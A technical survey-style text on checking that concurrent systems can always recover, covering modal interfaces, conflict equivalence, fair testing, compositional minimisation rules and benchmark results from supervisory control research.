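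If an interface fails the recoverability check, at least one of its implementations cannot recover. Such an interface has a state that can be reached through may moves but from which no path of must moves leads back. An implementation that includes the moves leading to this state, and only must moves from then on, follows all the rules but cannot get back from that state.

A component that passes the check still passes after refinement, because refinement only removes may moves, which can make fewer states reachable, and adds must moves, which can only add ways back. Composition can make the check fail, because a must move of one component is no longer a must move of the whole if another component does not guarantee it. The program therefore has to repeat the check on the composed interfaces. After that, a supplier can replace any component with a refinement without another check.

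Some implementations may recover even when an interface fails the check. A second test swaps the roles of may and must moves. If must moves alone can reach a state from which no sequence of may moves leads back, every implementation is unrecoverable. If an interface fails the first check but the second test does not rule out recovery, whether the component recovers may depend on what the suppliers build.

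In the cash machine, the arrival of a customer and the choice between a deposit and a withdrawal depend on the environment, so they are may moves and the check fails. If the bank can guarantee that a customer with a deposit can always come, the moves from *wait* to *read* and from *read* to *get* become must moves. The check then passes, no matter how many other customers withdraw.

### An interface for machine B

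In the two-resource example, machine B takes r2 first and then r1. Its interface could be as follows.

| State | Move | Kind | What B needs from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0, normal | fail | may | nothing |
| B1, failed | take r2 | must | r2 is free, or can become free while B waits |
| B2, holds r2 | take r1 | must | r1 is free, or can become free while B waits |
| B3, holds both | finish and release | must | both resources accept the release |

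If the surroundings meet the needs in the last column, B can return to normal from every state. "Can become free" means that every state the surroundings may reach has a path of must moves that frees the resource without involving B.

The remaining step is to check whether machine A and the resources meet these requirements. They do in B1, because if A holds r2, it also holds r1, so it can finish its repair and release both.

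When B is in B2, r1 is free if A is in A0 or A1, because A holds nothing in those states. If A is in A2, it holds r1 and can release it only after taking r2. Taking r2 is a must move for A, but r2 blocks it because B already holds r2, so it is not a must move of the whole. No path frees r1 without B, so the check fails at the jam, (A2, B2). The check can also identify the failed assumption, that r1 can become free *while B keeps r2*. A vaguer assumption, such as "A always releases r1 after its repair", would hide the failure because it is true of A on its own.

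If both machines take r1 first, the check passes, because r2 is always free for the machine that holds r1.

A timeout in just one machine is also enough, but only if it is a must move. Suppose A can give up r1 while it waits. If A's interface lists *give up* as a must move, A can always free r1, and B can then finish. If the interface lists it only as a may move, the check correctly fails, because a supplier could deliver a version of A without the timeout.

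### What standard interfaces leave out

Most interface theories ensure only that components never send each other something unexpected, or that each replacement component keeps the required moves. A composed system can meet both conditions and still have no way back to a recovered state. *Ensuring Reachability by Design* (2012) adds marked states to modal interfaces because the ability to reach a given state is in general not compositional.

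Interfaces that use only may and must moves cannot describe exactly the set of recoverable components. *Hennessy-Milner Logic with Greatest Fixed Points as a Complete Behavioural Specification Theory* (2013) develops such interfaces as a logic with greatest fixed points, which can express conditions that must hold at every step, such as AG. EF needs a least fixed point, because the path must reach its target after finitely many steps.

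Suppose an infinite series of machines in which the first allows repair after one failed attempt, the second after two, and so on. All of them are recoverable. A machine that never allows repair is unrecoverable, but for any number of steps, some machine in the series behaves identically for that long. A finite modal interface that admits the whole series must therefore admit the unrecoverable machine too, because the interface's rules concern only what is available at each step. A designer can exclude that machine by requiring repair after, for example, at most three failed attempts, but this also excludes recoverable machines that need four.

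*Quotient of Acceptance Specifications under Reachability Constraints* (Verdier and Raclet, 2014) solves this by making recoverability part of what it means to be a correct implementation. It also replaces may and must with a list of permitted *offers* for each state, where an offer is a set of events that the implementation makes available together. This can express "at least one of these", as when a supplier has to provide *reset* or *replace* for repairing a machine but can choose which. Neither is a must move, so the may/must check fails, but every version of the machine can recover if the technician always offers both.

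In this theory, two interfaces are compatible if and only if every pair of correct implementations is recoverable together. The test for compatibility has two parts. The first checks for deadlocks. Roughly, in every joint state the two components can reach, each permitted offer of one must share an event with each permitted offer of the other. If the technician may offer only *reset* and the machine only *replace*, they can get stuck.

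The second part checks for livelocks. Suppose the technician always offers *retry* and *reset*, while the machine always offers *retry* and *replace*. The only option they share is *retry*, so they repeat it forever. Forbidding the machine from ever making this offer would be too strict. A machine that offers *retry* and *replace* at one attempt and *retry* and *reset* at the next can recover, because both components offer *reset* at every second attempt. The test therefore has to examine whole loops and check that each one contains a point where both components offer the same exit.

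If two interfaces fail the test, Verdier and Raclet's method can compute the most general restriction of one that makes it compatible with the other. They use this to construct a quotient that guarantees recoverability, so a designer can derive what a missing component has to do. Their theory assumes that components are deterministic and share all their events. The algorithm that lists the loops tries every combination of events that could keep a loop going, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of events.

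Supervisory control tools check recoverability, but usually for the whole controlled system. Eclipse's *Reachability requirement annotations*, part of one such tool's documentation, describes how engineers can require that a goal state always stays reachable. If they state several goals, each must stay reachable separately. This would suit the two pumps that take turns, since each can always become idle, but they are never idle at the same time.

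## Which simplified descriptions of a component preserve recoverability

Good interfaces do not reduce the number of joint states. The usual way to reduce it is to replace a component with a smaller description before composing it with the others. The replacement must not change whether the whole system is recoverable, whatever the other components are.

The simplest way to shrink a state diagram is to merge states, but this can easily give wrong results. If the faulty and destroyed states are merged in the machine that can fail, retry, be repaired or be wrecked, the merged state keeps the transitions of both. *Repair* then leads from it to normal, so the smaller machine is recoverable although the original is not. Malik and colleagues point out that merging never removes a sequence of events, so if the merged machine passes a safety check, the original does too, though the merged machine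 may fail a check that the original passes. A recoverability check on the merged machine can be wrong either way, because merging can add a way back, as in this example, or join parts of two unrelated paths into a path to a trap that the original could never reach.

### Four conditions on a replacement

What an engineer needs is an equivalence, a rule that says which descriptions may stand in for each other. Malik and colleagues list four conditions for using one in a step-by-step check:

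1. Equivalent components stay equivalent when each is composed with the same third component. Otherwise a replacement that looks harmless by itself could change the system around it.
2. They also stay equivalent when the same events are hidden in both. Shared events become local as composition proceeds, so hiding often comes after a component has already been replaced.
3. If two components are equivalent, either both have the property or neither does. The final check sees only the last and smallest description, and its verdict has to apply to the original.
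4. Hiding events that the property does not mention never changes whether the property holds. Otherwise the hiding step could change the verdict without any replacement at all.

An equivalence that meets the first two conditions is a *congruence* for composition and hiding. If it meets all four, a program can simplify, hide and compose in any order and still get the right answer.

Recoverability depends only on which states are recovered. A common way to mark these states is to add a special event, ω. A component allows ω only in its recovered states, and all components must take it together. A program can then hide every local event except ω.

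The fourth condition depends on how the program hides an event. Replacing the event's name with the silent τ keeps the move in the diagram. Control engineers also use *natural projection*, which erases the event and builds a deterministic machine from the remaining sequences. If *wreck* is local and projection erases it, the resulting machine has no blocking state and can always be repaired. Projection is reliable only if it has the *observer property*, which means that whatever the component can visibly do after one history, it can also do after every other history that looks the same from outside. The projection here lacks this property because the histories "fail" and "fail, then wreck" look the same, but only the first allows a repair.

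### Equal traces

A *trace* is a sequence of visible events that a component can perform. *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (Van Glabbeek, 2010) proves that two components have the same safety properties in every context if and only if they have the same traces.

Traces are not enough for recoverability, because they record what a component did but not what it could no longer do afterward. For example, a machine in which *wreck* is silent has the same traces, with or without ω, as a machine that has no *wreck* at all. Both can fail, retry any number of times, be repaired and fail again, but only the first can end up destroyed.

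The problem does not arise for deterministic components, in which each trace leads to exactly one state. Two deterministic components with the same traces, including those that end in ω, behave identically in every system. But a step-by-step check requires hiding, which usually makes a component nondeterministic.

### Equal failures

The next candidate description is the component's set of failures, which adds information about what the component can refuse. A *failure* is a pair of a trace and a set of events such that the component can perform the trace and come to rest in a state that refuses all of those events. The silently wrecked machine has the failure (*fail*, {*retry*, *repair*}), and the machine without *wreck* does not. If two components have the same failures, a deadlock check gives the same result for both, because a deadlock is a failure in which the component refuses every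 event.

They are still not enough for recoverability. Suppose two machines can each fail into one of two modes. In reset mode a machine offers *reset* and *retry*, and in replace mode it offers *replace* and *retry*. Both *reset* and *replace* return it to normal. The machines differ only in what *retry* does. The switching machine changes mode at every retry, while the fixed machine stays in the same mode.

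After one failure and any number of retries, either machine may be in either mode, so the two have the same failures. Suppose each machine is served by a technician who has no spare parts and therefore refuses *replace*. In replace mode, the switching machine moves to reset mode after one retry, and the technician can then reset it, but the fixed machine can only retry forever. The system with the switching machine is therefore recoverable and the one with the fixed machine is not, although neither ever deadlocks.

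The fixed machine does better than the switching machine with some technicians. Suppose another technician also alternates, offering only *reset* before the first retry, only *replace* after it, only *reset* after the second, and so on. A switching machine that starts in replace mode is always one step out of phase with this technician, so it never recovers. The fixed machine recovers after at most one retry. *A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder* (Ware and Malik, 2011) gives a similar pair of components, neither of which can safely replace the other.

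In *Fair Testing*, Rensink and Vogler (2005) attribute the problem to loops. They use nearly the same pair of components and hide the looping event. The switching component can then always reach both options, whereas the fixed one has silently lost one. For components without loops, comparing failures gives the same result as the stronger comparison they propose, but a component that can fail and recover repeatedly always has loops.

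### Weak bisimulation

Weak bisimulation compares states instead of sequences. Two states match if, for every move from either state, the other has a move with the same visible event, possibly with silent moves before and after it, and the resulting states also match. Since ω counts as an event, if the component can silently reach a recovered state from one of two matching states, it can also do so from the other.

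Replacing a component with a weakly bisimilar one preserves recoverability. Suppose A and B are weakly bisimilar and the system containing A is recoverable. For any joint state that the system containing B can reach, the system containing A can reach a matching one, with the rest of the system in the same state. From there a path leads to a recovered state, and B can match each of A's moves on that path while the other components do what they did before. Silent loops don't affect this, because recoverability requires only that a path exists.

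Weak bisimulation also takes little computation, but it keeps distinctions that no environment can detect. Suppose a failed machine needs an inspection, and then either a reset or a replacement. In the *early* version, the failure determines which. In the *late* version, both are still possible when the inspection starts. This difference means the two versions are not weakly bisimilar.

Yet the same environments make both machines recoverable. The environment must allow the inspection and then be able to provide either a reset or a replacement, because either machine may need one or the other. When the need was settled doesn't change what the environment must do, so a coarser equivalence could merge the two states that the early machine can fail into.

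### Conflict equivalence

Conflict equivalence drops every distinction of this kind. Two components G and H are conflict equivalent if, for every component T,

$$G \parallel T \text{ is recoverable} \iff H \parallel T \text{ is recoverable},$$

where ∥ stands for composition. T represents the rest of the system, which nobody needs to know yet.

Malik and colleagues report that conflict equivalence meets all four conditions and is the coarsest equivalence that does, meaning that it treats as many components as possible as interchangeable. To see why it is the coarsest, suppose another equivalence meets the first and third conditions and treats G and H as equivalent. By the first condition, G ∥ T and H ∥ T are equivalent for every T. By the third, both are recoverable or neither is. This is the definition of conflict equivalence, so G and H are conflict equivalent. Treating any more components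 as interchangeable would therefore lead to a wrong verdict on recoverability in at least one system.

A description that preserves recoverability can be much simpler than the component itself when the component has traps of its own. Suppose a machine can be started, and the only way back to normal is *stop*, which sometimes destroys it. An environment that allows *start* but not *stop* leaves the machine running forever, and one that allows both may destroy it. So any environment that can ever start the machine makes the system unrecoverable. Ware and Malik call a trace like *start* a *certain conflict*. The simplified description can replace everything after *start* with a single dead state, however complicated the running machine is.

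The simplified machine, however, is reliable only for checking recoverability. For example, it can no longer perform *stop*, so a check of the safety property "*stop* never happens" would wrongly pass.

Conflict equivalence is also hard to compute. For each state a component can reach, the environment must be able to take part in at least one path from that state to a recovered one. Comparing these requirements one by one is not enough, because they can accumulate. Ware and Malik give an example of two conflict-equivalent components. One needs two more steps of a certain kind before it can finish. The other needs only one, but after that step it may silently move to a state where it needs another.

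Malik and colleagues compare how much computation it takes to turn a component into a *normal form*, a standard description shared by all equivalent components. In the table, *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of transitions and *k* the number of events. CTL* is a logic that contains CTL. Plain bisimulation, unlike weak bisimulation, treats silent moves like any other moves.

| Equivalence | What it preserves | Worst-case cost | Never larger than the original? |
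|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | all CTL* properties | $m \log n$ | yes |
| Weak bisimulation | safety, recoverability | $n^3$ | yes |
| Equal traces | safety | $m \cdot 2^n$ | no |
| Equal failures | absence of deadlock | $m \cdot 2^n$ | no |
| Conflict equivalence | recoverability | $k \cdot 2^{5n}$ | no |

For a component with ten states, the bound is about a thousand steps for weak bisimulation and about $10^{15}$ steps per event for conflict equivalence. As of the 2023 survey, nobody had used the normal form for conflict equivalence in a step-by-step check. Tools instead apply rules that preserve conflict equivalence but don't make every simplification it allows.

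### Fair testing

Concurrency theorists reached almost the same equivalence through testing theory, where a *test* is a component with a special success event, and two components are equivalent if they pass the same tests. Under *must testing*, one of several definitions of passing, every run has to reach success, so a component that could retry silently forever fails. This is too strict for a network protocol that resends lost messages, because hiding the resending creates a silent loop.

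Rensink and Vogler use *should testing*, also known as fair testing. A component passes a test if success is still possible from every state the two can reach together, written AG EF *success*. As with recoverability, in finite systems this is equivalent to success in every strongly fair run.

Should testing came from a search for the coarsest relation that preserves a modest property, that some visible event is still possible after any number of silent moves. Equality of failures preserves this property but is not itself preserved by hiding. Adding just enough distinctions to fix this gives a relation that parallel composition does not preserve. Requiring the relation to be preserved by both operations at once leads to should testing. Someone who only wants to rule out dead ends therefore needs the same equivalence as someone who wants success to stay possible.

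*Fair testing revisited* (Malik, Streader and Reeves, 2004) shows that the conflict-based comparison generalises fair testing. The main difference is that conflict equivalence requires the component, as well as the test, to be in a recovered state, so the component may have traps of its own. In fair testing, only the test determines success, as if every state of the component counted as recovered. Ware and Malik explain that the two equivalences agree once each component's certain conflicts have been merged into a single dead state, so a procedure that decides one can then decide the other.

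### The redial button

Everything so far assumes one fixed set of recovered states. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve, in *Liveness, Fairness and Impossible Futures*, show what can go wrong without that assumption. In their example, Pete's phone can keep redialling a number until a call connects. He loses several business opportunities, then discovers that redialling can corrupt the phone's data, after which every attempt fails. The vendor refuses to pay because a certification company has declared the phone equivalent to its specification. The company used ready simulation, an equivalence that is stricter than equal failures but still does not detect the bug.

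Fair testing would catch this bug unless persistent redialling can sometimes repair the data. In that case, the phone is fair-testing equivalent to its specification, even though some attempts are still certain to fail before Pete presses the button. No test can reveal this, because a test that gives up after one failed call also fails on a healthy phone, where any call may fail, and a test that keeps trying can still succeed on the faulty one.

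Pete wants every attempt to have a chance. To express such requirements, van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve define a property AGEF(σ, G), where σ is a trace and G is a set of possible continuations. A component *p* has this property if

$$\text{for every } p' \text{ with } p \stackrel{\sigma}{\Rightarrow} p', \text{ there is a } \rho \in G \text{ with } p' \stackrel{\rho}{\Rightarrow}.$$

The property holds if, whatever state the component is in after σ, it can still perform at least one of the continuations in G. Pete's requirement consists of one such property for each number *k* of failed calls, where σ is "try, fail" repeated *k* times and G contains only "try, connect".

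If a component does not have the property, it can perform σ and reach a state from which nothing in G is possible. The pair (σ, G) is then one of its *impossible futures*. Two components are impossible-futures equivalent if they have the same impossible futures. Equivalent components therefore have the same AGEF properties. This equivalence is finer than fair testing and coarser than weak bisimulation.

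The two inspection machines show the difference. Let σ be *fail*, and let G contain only "inspect, reset". The late machine has this property because a reset is always still possible right after it fails. The early machine does not, because it may already need a replacement by then. No environment can make one machine recoverable and the other not, but an owner who wants a chance of avoiding a replacement after each failure has a reason to prefer the late one.

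### Properties that a test can detect

An AGEF property is *testable* if some test separates the components that have it from those that do not. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prove that, apart from trivial cases, AGEF(σ, G) is testable exactly when the first event of every continuation in G is itself a continuation in G. "After a failure, an inspection is possible" is therefore testable, but "after a failure, an inspection followed by a reset is possible" is not.

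A congruence here is an equivalence relation that is preserved under parallel composition and the blocking of chosen events. Every such congruence provably falls into one of four classes.

| AGEF properties that the congruence respects | Example |
|---|---|
| All | weak bisimulation |
| All testable ones, but no others | fair testing |
| All safety properties, but no others except trivial ones | equal traces |
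| None except trivial ones | a version of equal failures that ignores everything after an endless silent loop |

This scheme covers safety because G can be empty. No component can perform a continuation from an empty set, so AGEF(σ, ∅) holds only if σ never happens.

The proof starts with a congruence that treats two components as equivalent although they differ in at least one AGEF property. Placing each component in the same surroundings gives two larger systems, which the congruence must also treat as equivalent. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve construct surroundings that make these systems differ in any chosen non-testable AGEF property. A congruence that preserves even one non-testable AGEF property, such as Pete's requirement, must therefore preserve every AGEF property, so it must be impossible-futures equivalence or something finer.

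Another weakness of fair testing is that an equation describing a component can have two solutions that fair testing itself distinguishes. An example is "X can retry and then behave like X again, or retry and then allow a repair". A component that never loses the chance of a repair satisfies this equation. Up to fair testing, so does one whose first retry may remove that chance for good. Proving that a component satisfies the equation therefore does not establish which of the two it is. Impossible-futures equivalence, with a small addition for initial silent moves, avoids this because such equations then have only one solution.

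### From possible to guaranteed, one promise at a time

AGEF properties require an outcome, such as recovery, to be possible from every state that the component may be in after σ. They are stronger than a claim such as "this machine may be repaired at some point", which holds even if most failures are fatal. Van Glabbeek quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's view that verifying possibility properties "tells you nothing interesting about a system", which is a fair criticism of the weaker kind of claim.

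Together, they can even amount to a guarantee. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve consider promises of the form "after σ, one of the continuations in G will eventually be completed", which lapse if some visible event rules out all of G. They assume a strong kind of fairness, under which a run cannot forever avoid a set of states that stays reachable throughout. For finite systems this amounts to strong fairness. For the machine with an unlimited wear counter, it also excludes the endless run that strong fairness allows, because the normal state stays reachable throughout.

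Under this assumption, they prove that each such promise is equivalent to a conjunction of AGEF properties, one for every point at which the promise is still open. For example, the promise "after *a*, either *b* or *c* followed by *d* will happen" becomes two properties:

- after *a*, it is possible to do *b*, or *c* followed by *d*;
- after *a* and *c*, it is possible to do *d*.

If something is bound to happen, it must stay possible until it happens. Conversely, if it always stays possible, fairness guarantees that it eventually happens. The AGEF properties do not depend on fairness, so van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prefer to verify them directly, without assuming fairness.

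Recoverability is a conjunction of this kind. Let G be the set of all sequences that end with their first ω. A component is recoverable if, after every trace without ω, it can still complete some sequence in G. Most of these AGEF properties are not testable individually, but van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve also prove that the whole conjunction belonging to a promise is always testable, so the coarser equivalences are enough for recoverability.

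### Choosing an equivalence

Conflict equivalence allows the most simplification when the set of recovered states is fixed and recoverability is the only property to check. The set must be fixed before simplifying any component, because components that are equivalent for one set may not be equivalent for another. A specification with several separate goals therefore needs either one simplification per goal or a finer equivalence that works for all of them.

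Some recovery targets depend on past events. Suppose that after an emergency stop, a crane must always be able to return to its parking position. A small extra component can track whether this requirement is pending. It leaves its recovered state at each emergency stop and returns to it when the crane parks. The requirement is now ordinary recoverability of a slightly larger system, and the coarser equivalence is still enough, provided that the stop and parking events remain visible until the extra component has been added to the composition.

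This does not work for a target that concerns a particular moment, such as "the next attempt can succeed". An extra component that got stuck after a failed attempt would reject healthy phones as well as faulty ones. Such a target needs impossible-futures equivalence or something finer. Weak bisimulation is the practical choice because it takes little computation and never enlarges a component. It is also safer if the requirements may change. Van Glabbeek recommends proving the finest equivalence that holds, since the result carries over to every coarser one that a later application might need.

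## Checking a system by simplifying and combining components in steps

A program that can replace components with smaller equivalent ones does not have to build the whole system. It can simplify and combine components in turn until the model is small enough to check directly. Susanne Graf and Bernhard Steffen proposed this method, known as compositional minimisation, in 1990. For recoverability, Malik and colleagues describe a version based on conflict equivalence, which treats two components as the same if they give the same verdict in every environment. The steps are:

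1. Hide each component's local events, which turns them into silent moves.
2. Simplify each component.
3. Choose a small group of components and compose them.
4. Hide the events that only this group uses.
5. Simplify the result, put it in place of the group, and return to step 3.
6. When only one or two models remain, check directly whether every reachable state has a path to a recovered one.

The repairable machine without *wreck*, together with its technician, is a small test case. *Leave* and *return* are local to the technician, so hiding them creates a silent loop between free and away, and those two states merge into one recovered state that always allows *repair*. In the machine, *fail* becomes a silent move, and *retry* becomes a silent move from faulty to itself, which the program can delete. The composition then has two states instead of four. *Repair* is now local as well, and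 hiding it creates a loop between the two states, so they also merge. The single remaining state is recovered, so the system is recoverable.

If the machine can also be wrecked, the check ends even sooner. With *fail* and *wreck* both silent, the machine can be destroyed, and no other component can prevent it. The program reduces the machine to a single dead state before composing anything, and a system cannot recover if one of its components has no recovered state.

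### Reductions that merge or remove states

Weak bisimulation merges states that allow the same visible events and then lead to matching states. Suppose a machine can jam in its feeder or on its belt, and *clear* ends either jam, but the belt runs a hidden self-test before *clear* can happen. Weak bisimulation merges the feeder jam, the belt jam before the test and the belt jam after it into one state.

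The other rules use the extra freedom that conflict equivalence allows. Two of these rules apply only to *incoming-equivalent* states. Two states are incoming-equivalent if the component can reach them from the same states by the same visible events, with any number of silent moves in between, and if it can reach either both or neither from the start by silent moves alone.

The **Active Events Rule** merges incoming-equivalent states that allow the same next events, including ω, the event that marks recovered states. The early inspection machine has two such states after *fail*. Both allow only *inspect*, but one will need a reset and the other a replacement. Merging them produces the late machine, in which the need for a reset or a replacement is determined only after *inspect*. If another event, *overheat*, led only to the state that needs a replacement, the two states would not be incoming-equivalent,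 and merging them would wrongly allow a reset after overheating.

The **Silent Continuation Rule** merges incoming-equivalent states if each can move silently to a *stable* state, one with no silent moves. Suppose a failed machine starts hot, then silently becomes warm and then cold. It accepts *flush* when hot, *reset* when warm and *replace* when cold, and each returns it to normal. Nobody can stop the machine from cooling, so the environment has to be able to replace it in any case. The rule therefore merges hot and warm into one state that accepts *flush* or *reset* and can silently become cold.

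Two further rules remove a state altogether, once the program has merged any silent loops:

- The **Only Silent Incoming Rule** applies if only silent moves lead into a state and at least one silent move leads out. The program deletes the state and copies its outgoing moves to its predecessors. Warm is such a state, so this rule would give the same result as the previous one.
- The **Only Silent Outgoing Rule** applies if a state has only silent moves out of it. The program deletes the state and redirects its incoming moves to its successors. For example, if *fail* leads to a diagnosis that silently ends in "needs a reset" or "needs a replacement", *fail* can lead directly to those two states.

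### Limited certain conflicts

A component may be able to reach a recovered state even when no environment can make the system recoverable. Malik and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the machine that *stop* sometimes destroys. Event *a* leads from state 0 to state 1. From state 1, event *b* may lead to state 3, which is recovered, or to state 2, which is blocking. Event *a* is therefore a certain conflict, like *start* in that machine, because any environment that allows it makes the system unrecoverable.

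The **Limited Certain Conflicts Rule** finds such states in rounds. It begins with the blocking states, here only state 2. Each round then adds every state whose paths to recovery all risk ending up in the set, either through a silent move or because an event on the path might lead there instead. State 1 can recover only by *b*, so the first round adds it. State 0 stays out if it is recovered. The program then merges states 1 and 2 into one dead state, which makes state 3 unreachable, leaving two states instead of four.

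The rule does not find every certain conflict. Suppose a failed machine is in one of two conditions that look the same from outside. Only coolant can fix the first, but coolant destroys the machine in the second, where only a restart helps. An environment that offers coolant may destroy the machine, and one that does not may leave it stuck, so failure is a certain conflict. The rule misses this because each condition, considered by itself, has a safe way to recover. Finding all certain conflicts can take exponential time, and Malik and colleagues report that implementing this full search did not speed up the overall check.

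### The two-resource jam, step by step

The same reductions find the jam in the two-resource example. Each resource has three states: free, held by A, and held by B. Composing machine A with both resources produces 11 joint states. All of A's events are now local, so only three events remain visible: B takes r1, B takes r2, and B releases both.

| What B holds | Joint states | After simplification |
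|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | one recovered state, since A can silently go around its whole repair loop |
| r1 only | 2 | one state, from which B can take r2 |
| Both | 2 | one state, from which B can release both |
| r2 only | 3 | one dead state |

One of the three states in the last row is the jam, in which A has already taken r1. A can reach it silently from the other two by failing and taking r1, so all three are certain conflicts.

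The simplified model has four states and amounts to a rule that B must take r1 before r2. This is the lock-ordering convention from earlier, which the program derived using only A and the resources. Composing the model with the original B, which takes r2 first, leads to the dead state, while composing it with a version of B that takes r1 first gives a recoverable system.

### Choosing what to combine

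Combining the components in any order gives the right verdict, but a bad order can produce intermediate models too large to store. Designers can choose the order themselves if the components form natural groups; otherwise the program picks an order by guesswork.

Pilbrow and Malik, in *An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification Using Special Events*, describe a two-step choice. For each event, the program considers the group of all components that use it, because composing them makes at least that event local. It then picks the group with the lowest score. One of the scores they test is

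$$\frac{\text{events still shared after composing}}{\text{all events in the group}} \times \text{product of the state counts}.$$

In the two-resource example, once *fail* is hidden, A and r1 score 4/5 × 12 = 9.6, while A and both resources score 3/6 × 36 = 18. The program would therefore choose A and r1, which have the lower score. But composing them hides only one more event, and none of the reductions above can merge any of the resulting six states. The larger group shrinks from 11 states to four, despite its worse score.

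Other scores use the actual size of each composition or the number of outside components with which the group shares events. The program can reduce the work of measuring actual sizes by abandoning a composition as soon as it grows larger than the best one so far. None of the scores is best for every system. For one model of a toy railway, the time ranged from 6.3 seconds to more than eight minutes depending on the strategy.

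Pilbrow and Malik also limit the effect of a bad guess. If a composition exceeds 100,000 states, the program abandons it and tries another group. If every group fails, it tries to check the remaining components directly, with a limit of 100 million states.

The program can simplify more if it uses what it already knows about the rest of the system, instead of allowing for every possible environment. Pilbrow and Malik look for four kinds of event:

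- *Always enabled* events, which the other components never refuse. These can often be treated much like silent moves, but not simply hidden, because they may still change another component's state.
- *Selfloop-only* events, which never change the state of any other component.
- *Failing* events, which always take some component to a blocking state.
- *Blocked* events, which some component never allows, as with the interlock that prevents *wreck*.

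A program can find all four by looking at the components one at a time.

### Counters and other shared variables

Many models contain counters, such as one for the workpieces in a buffer. An *extended finite-state machine* is a state diagram with variables, each with finitely many possible values. Every transition has a formula that specifies when it can happen and how it changes the variables. For example, a transition with the formula *x′ = x + 1* increases *x* by one and cannot happen when *x* is at its maximum.

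One can translate such a model into ordinary components, but each formula may then need a separate event for every combination of values. Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian, in *An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification of Extended Finite-State Machines*, give the example of several production lines that share a buffer. With *M* lines and a capacity of *C*, a single formula that checks for free space can produce up to $M \cdot C^M$ events. For three lines, that is 648 events at a capacity of 6 and 81,000 at a capacity of 30.

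Their algorithm avoids this by treating each formula as the name of an event for as long as possible. When a variable is local, meaning only one component uses it, the algorithm replaces it with extra states, one for each value. This simplifies many formulas. A transition whose formula is now always true becomes silent, and the algorithm can delete a loop that only tests a variable. If no variable is local, the algorithm composes two components and tries again.

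The new algorithm, which simplifies and combines components in steps, was compared with two alternatives. One translates the model first and then simplifies it in steps, and the other checks the whole system symbolically. One test was a production line in which each cell can send faulty workpieces back for rework. The symbolic check could not handle more than two cells. Translating first was faster for short lines, but its running time grew with the square of the number of cells, while the new algorithm's grew linearly. The new algorithm became faster beyond 180 cells, or beyond 21 in a version of the line that could block.

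In the test with three parallel lines, the method of translating first soon failed as the buffers' capacity increased, and the symbolic check slowed sharply as the number of buffers increased. The new algorithm handled both increases well.

In these models, a component's variables do not affect whether it has recovered, so a full buffer counts as recovered if the machines around it have recovered. Anyone who wants recovery to require an empty buffer has to add a state that the system can enter only when the buffer is empty.

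### Benchmark results

In *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence* (2006), Flordal and Malik tested the stepwise method on industrial models and on artificial models that they could make as large as they liked. They used a desktop computer with 512 MB of memory. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Components | Joint states | Largest intermediate model | Time | Recoverable? |
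|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW central locking | 65 | $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 1,897 states | 5.0 s | yes |
| Blocking version of the same | 64 | $6.3 \times 10^{10}$ | 11 states | 0.13 s | no |
| Metal-processing cell | 67 | $3.0 \times 10^{11}$ | 810 states | 5.4 s | yes |
| Automated manufacturing system | 117 | $1.0 \times 10^{9}$ | 1,050 states | 6.2 s | yes |
| 1,024 dining philosophers | 2,048 | $8.5 \times 10^{674}$ | 35 states | 41 s | no |
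| Transfer line with 512 cells | 2,560 | $5.8 \times 10^{924}$ | 24 states | 3.3 min | yes |

The dining philosophers are a textbook version of the two-resource jam, in which each philosopher needs two forks and shares each with a neighbour. The last two rows are less impressive than they look, because these models repeat one small pattern and the program solves nearly the same small problem many times. The time for the transfer line grew faster than linearly with the number of subsystems, although Flordal and Malik describe the growth as linear. Doubling the line from 128 to 256 cells increased the time from 5.7 to 29 seconds, and doubling it again increased the time to 3.3 minutes.

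In most of these models, weak bisimulation removed the most states, but the results varied. None of the rules based on conflict equivalence applied in one small manufacturing system, while in a closely related one they accounted for most of the reduction. In *Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control*, Flordal and Malik (2009) extended the method to safety properties by translating them into recoverability problems, and again reported considerable improvements over other methods.

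Pilbrow and Malik later tested 26 models, most of them with between $10^8$ and $10^{17}$ joint states, and checked many of them in a few seconds. They also measured how much each reduction contributed across all the models:

| Reduction | States removed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of weak bisimulation | 323,170 | 112.8 s |
| Limited certain conflicts | 70,550 | 1.5 s |
| Merging states that the same traces reach, if both have silent moves | 42,838 | 7.8 s |
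| Merging silent loops | 42,690 | 1.0 s |
| Only Silent Outgoing | 20,409 | 2.3 s |
| Active Events and a generalised Silent Continuation | 18,585 | 22.8 s |
| Only Silent Incoming | 17,779 | 2.1 s |

The variant of weak bisimulation accounted for about 60% of the states removed and two thirds of the time. The limited certain conflicts rule removed far more states per second than any other rule except the merging of silent loops. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Active Events Rule, because the program applied it only after weak bisimulation had removed many states.

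Using information about the rest of the system made the biggest difference for PROFIsafe, a communication protocol for safety equipment. The program exceeded its limit on all three PROFIsafe models without selfloop-only events, but checked the middle one in 5.5 seconds when it used them. Adding always enabled events increased the time to 52.5 seconds, probably because it changed which components the program combined first.

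### From a failed check to a counterexample

When a system fails the check, an engineer needs to know which sequence of events leads to the blocking state. The final model is little help, because most of its events are hidden and each of its states may stand for many original ones. The program therefore has to work backward through its steps to restore the missing details.

In the two-resource example, the simplified model of A and the resources reaches its dead state when B takes r2. Before the program merged the certain conflicts, this event led to a state from which A could reach the jam through two silent moves, which were "A fails" and "A takes r1" before hiding. Adding B's failure at the start gives the full counterexample: B fails, B takes r2, A fails, A takes r1.

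For weak bisimulation and most of the other rules, the program only has to search the component that it simplified at that step. It looks for a path with the same visible events, adding silent moves where necessary. The certain conflicts rule can be harder, as Malik and colleagues explain. In the example with *a* and *b*, the simplified component is dead after *a*, but the original is in state 1 and could still recover. The counterexample continues to state 2 if the other components can allow *b*, and ends in state 1 if they never will. To find out, the program has to search the rest of the system, which can take much longer. Malik and Ware develop algorithms for this in *On the Computation of Counterexamples in Compositional Nonblocking Verification*.

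### When the method fails

The method depends on most events being local, meaning that each involves only a few components. If most events involve many components, almost no events can be hidden after composing a few components, and the intermediate models grow nearly as fast as the full system would. An event that every component responds to, such as a clock tick or an emergency stop, stays visible until the last composition, unless the program can verify that it hardly affects the other components.

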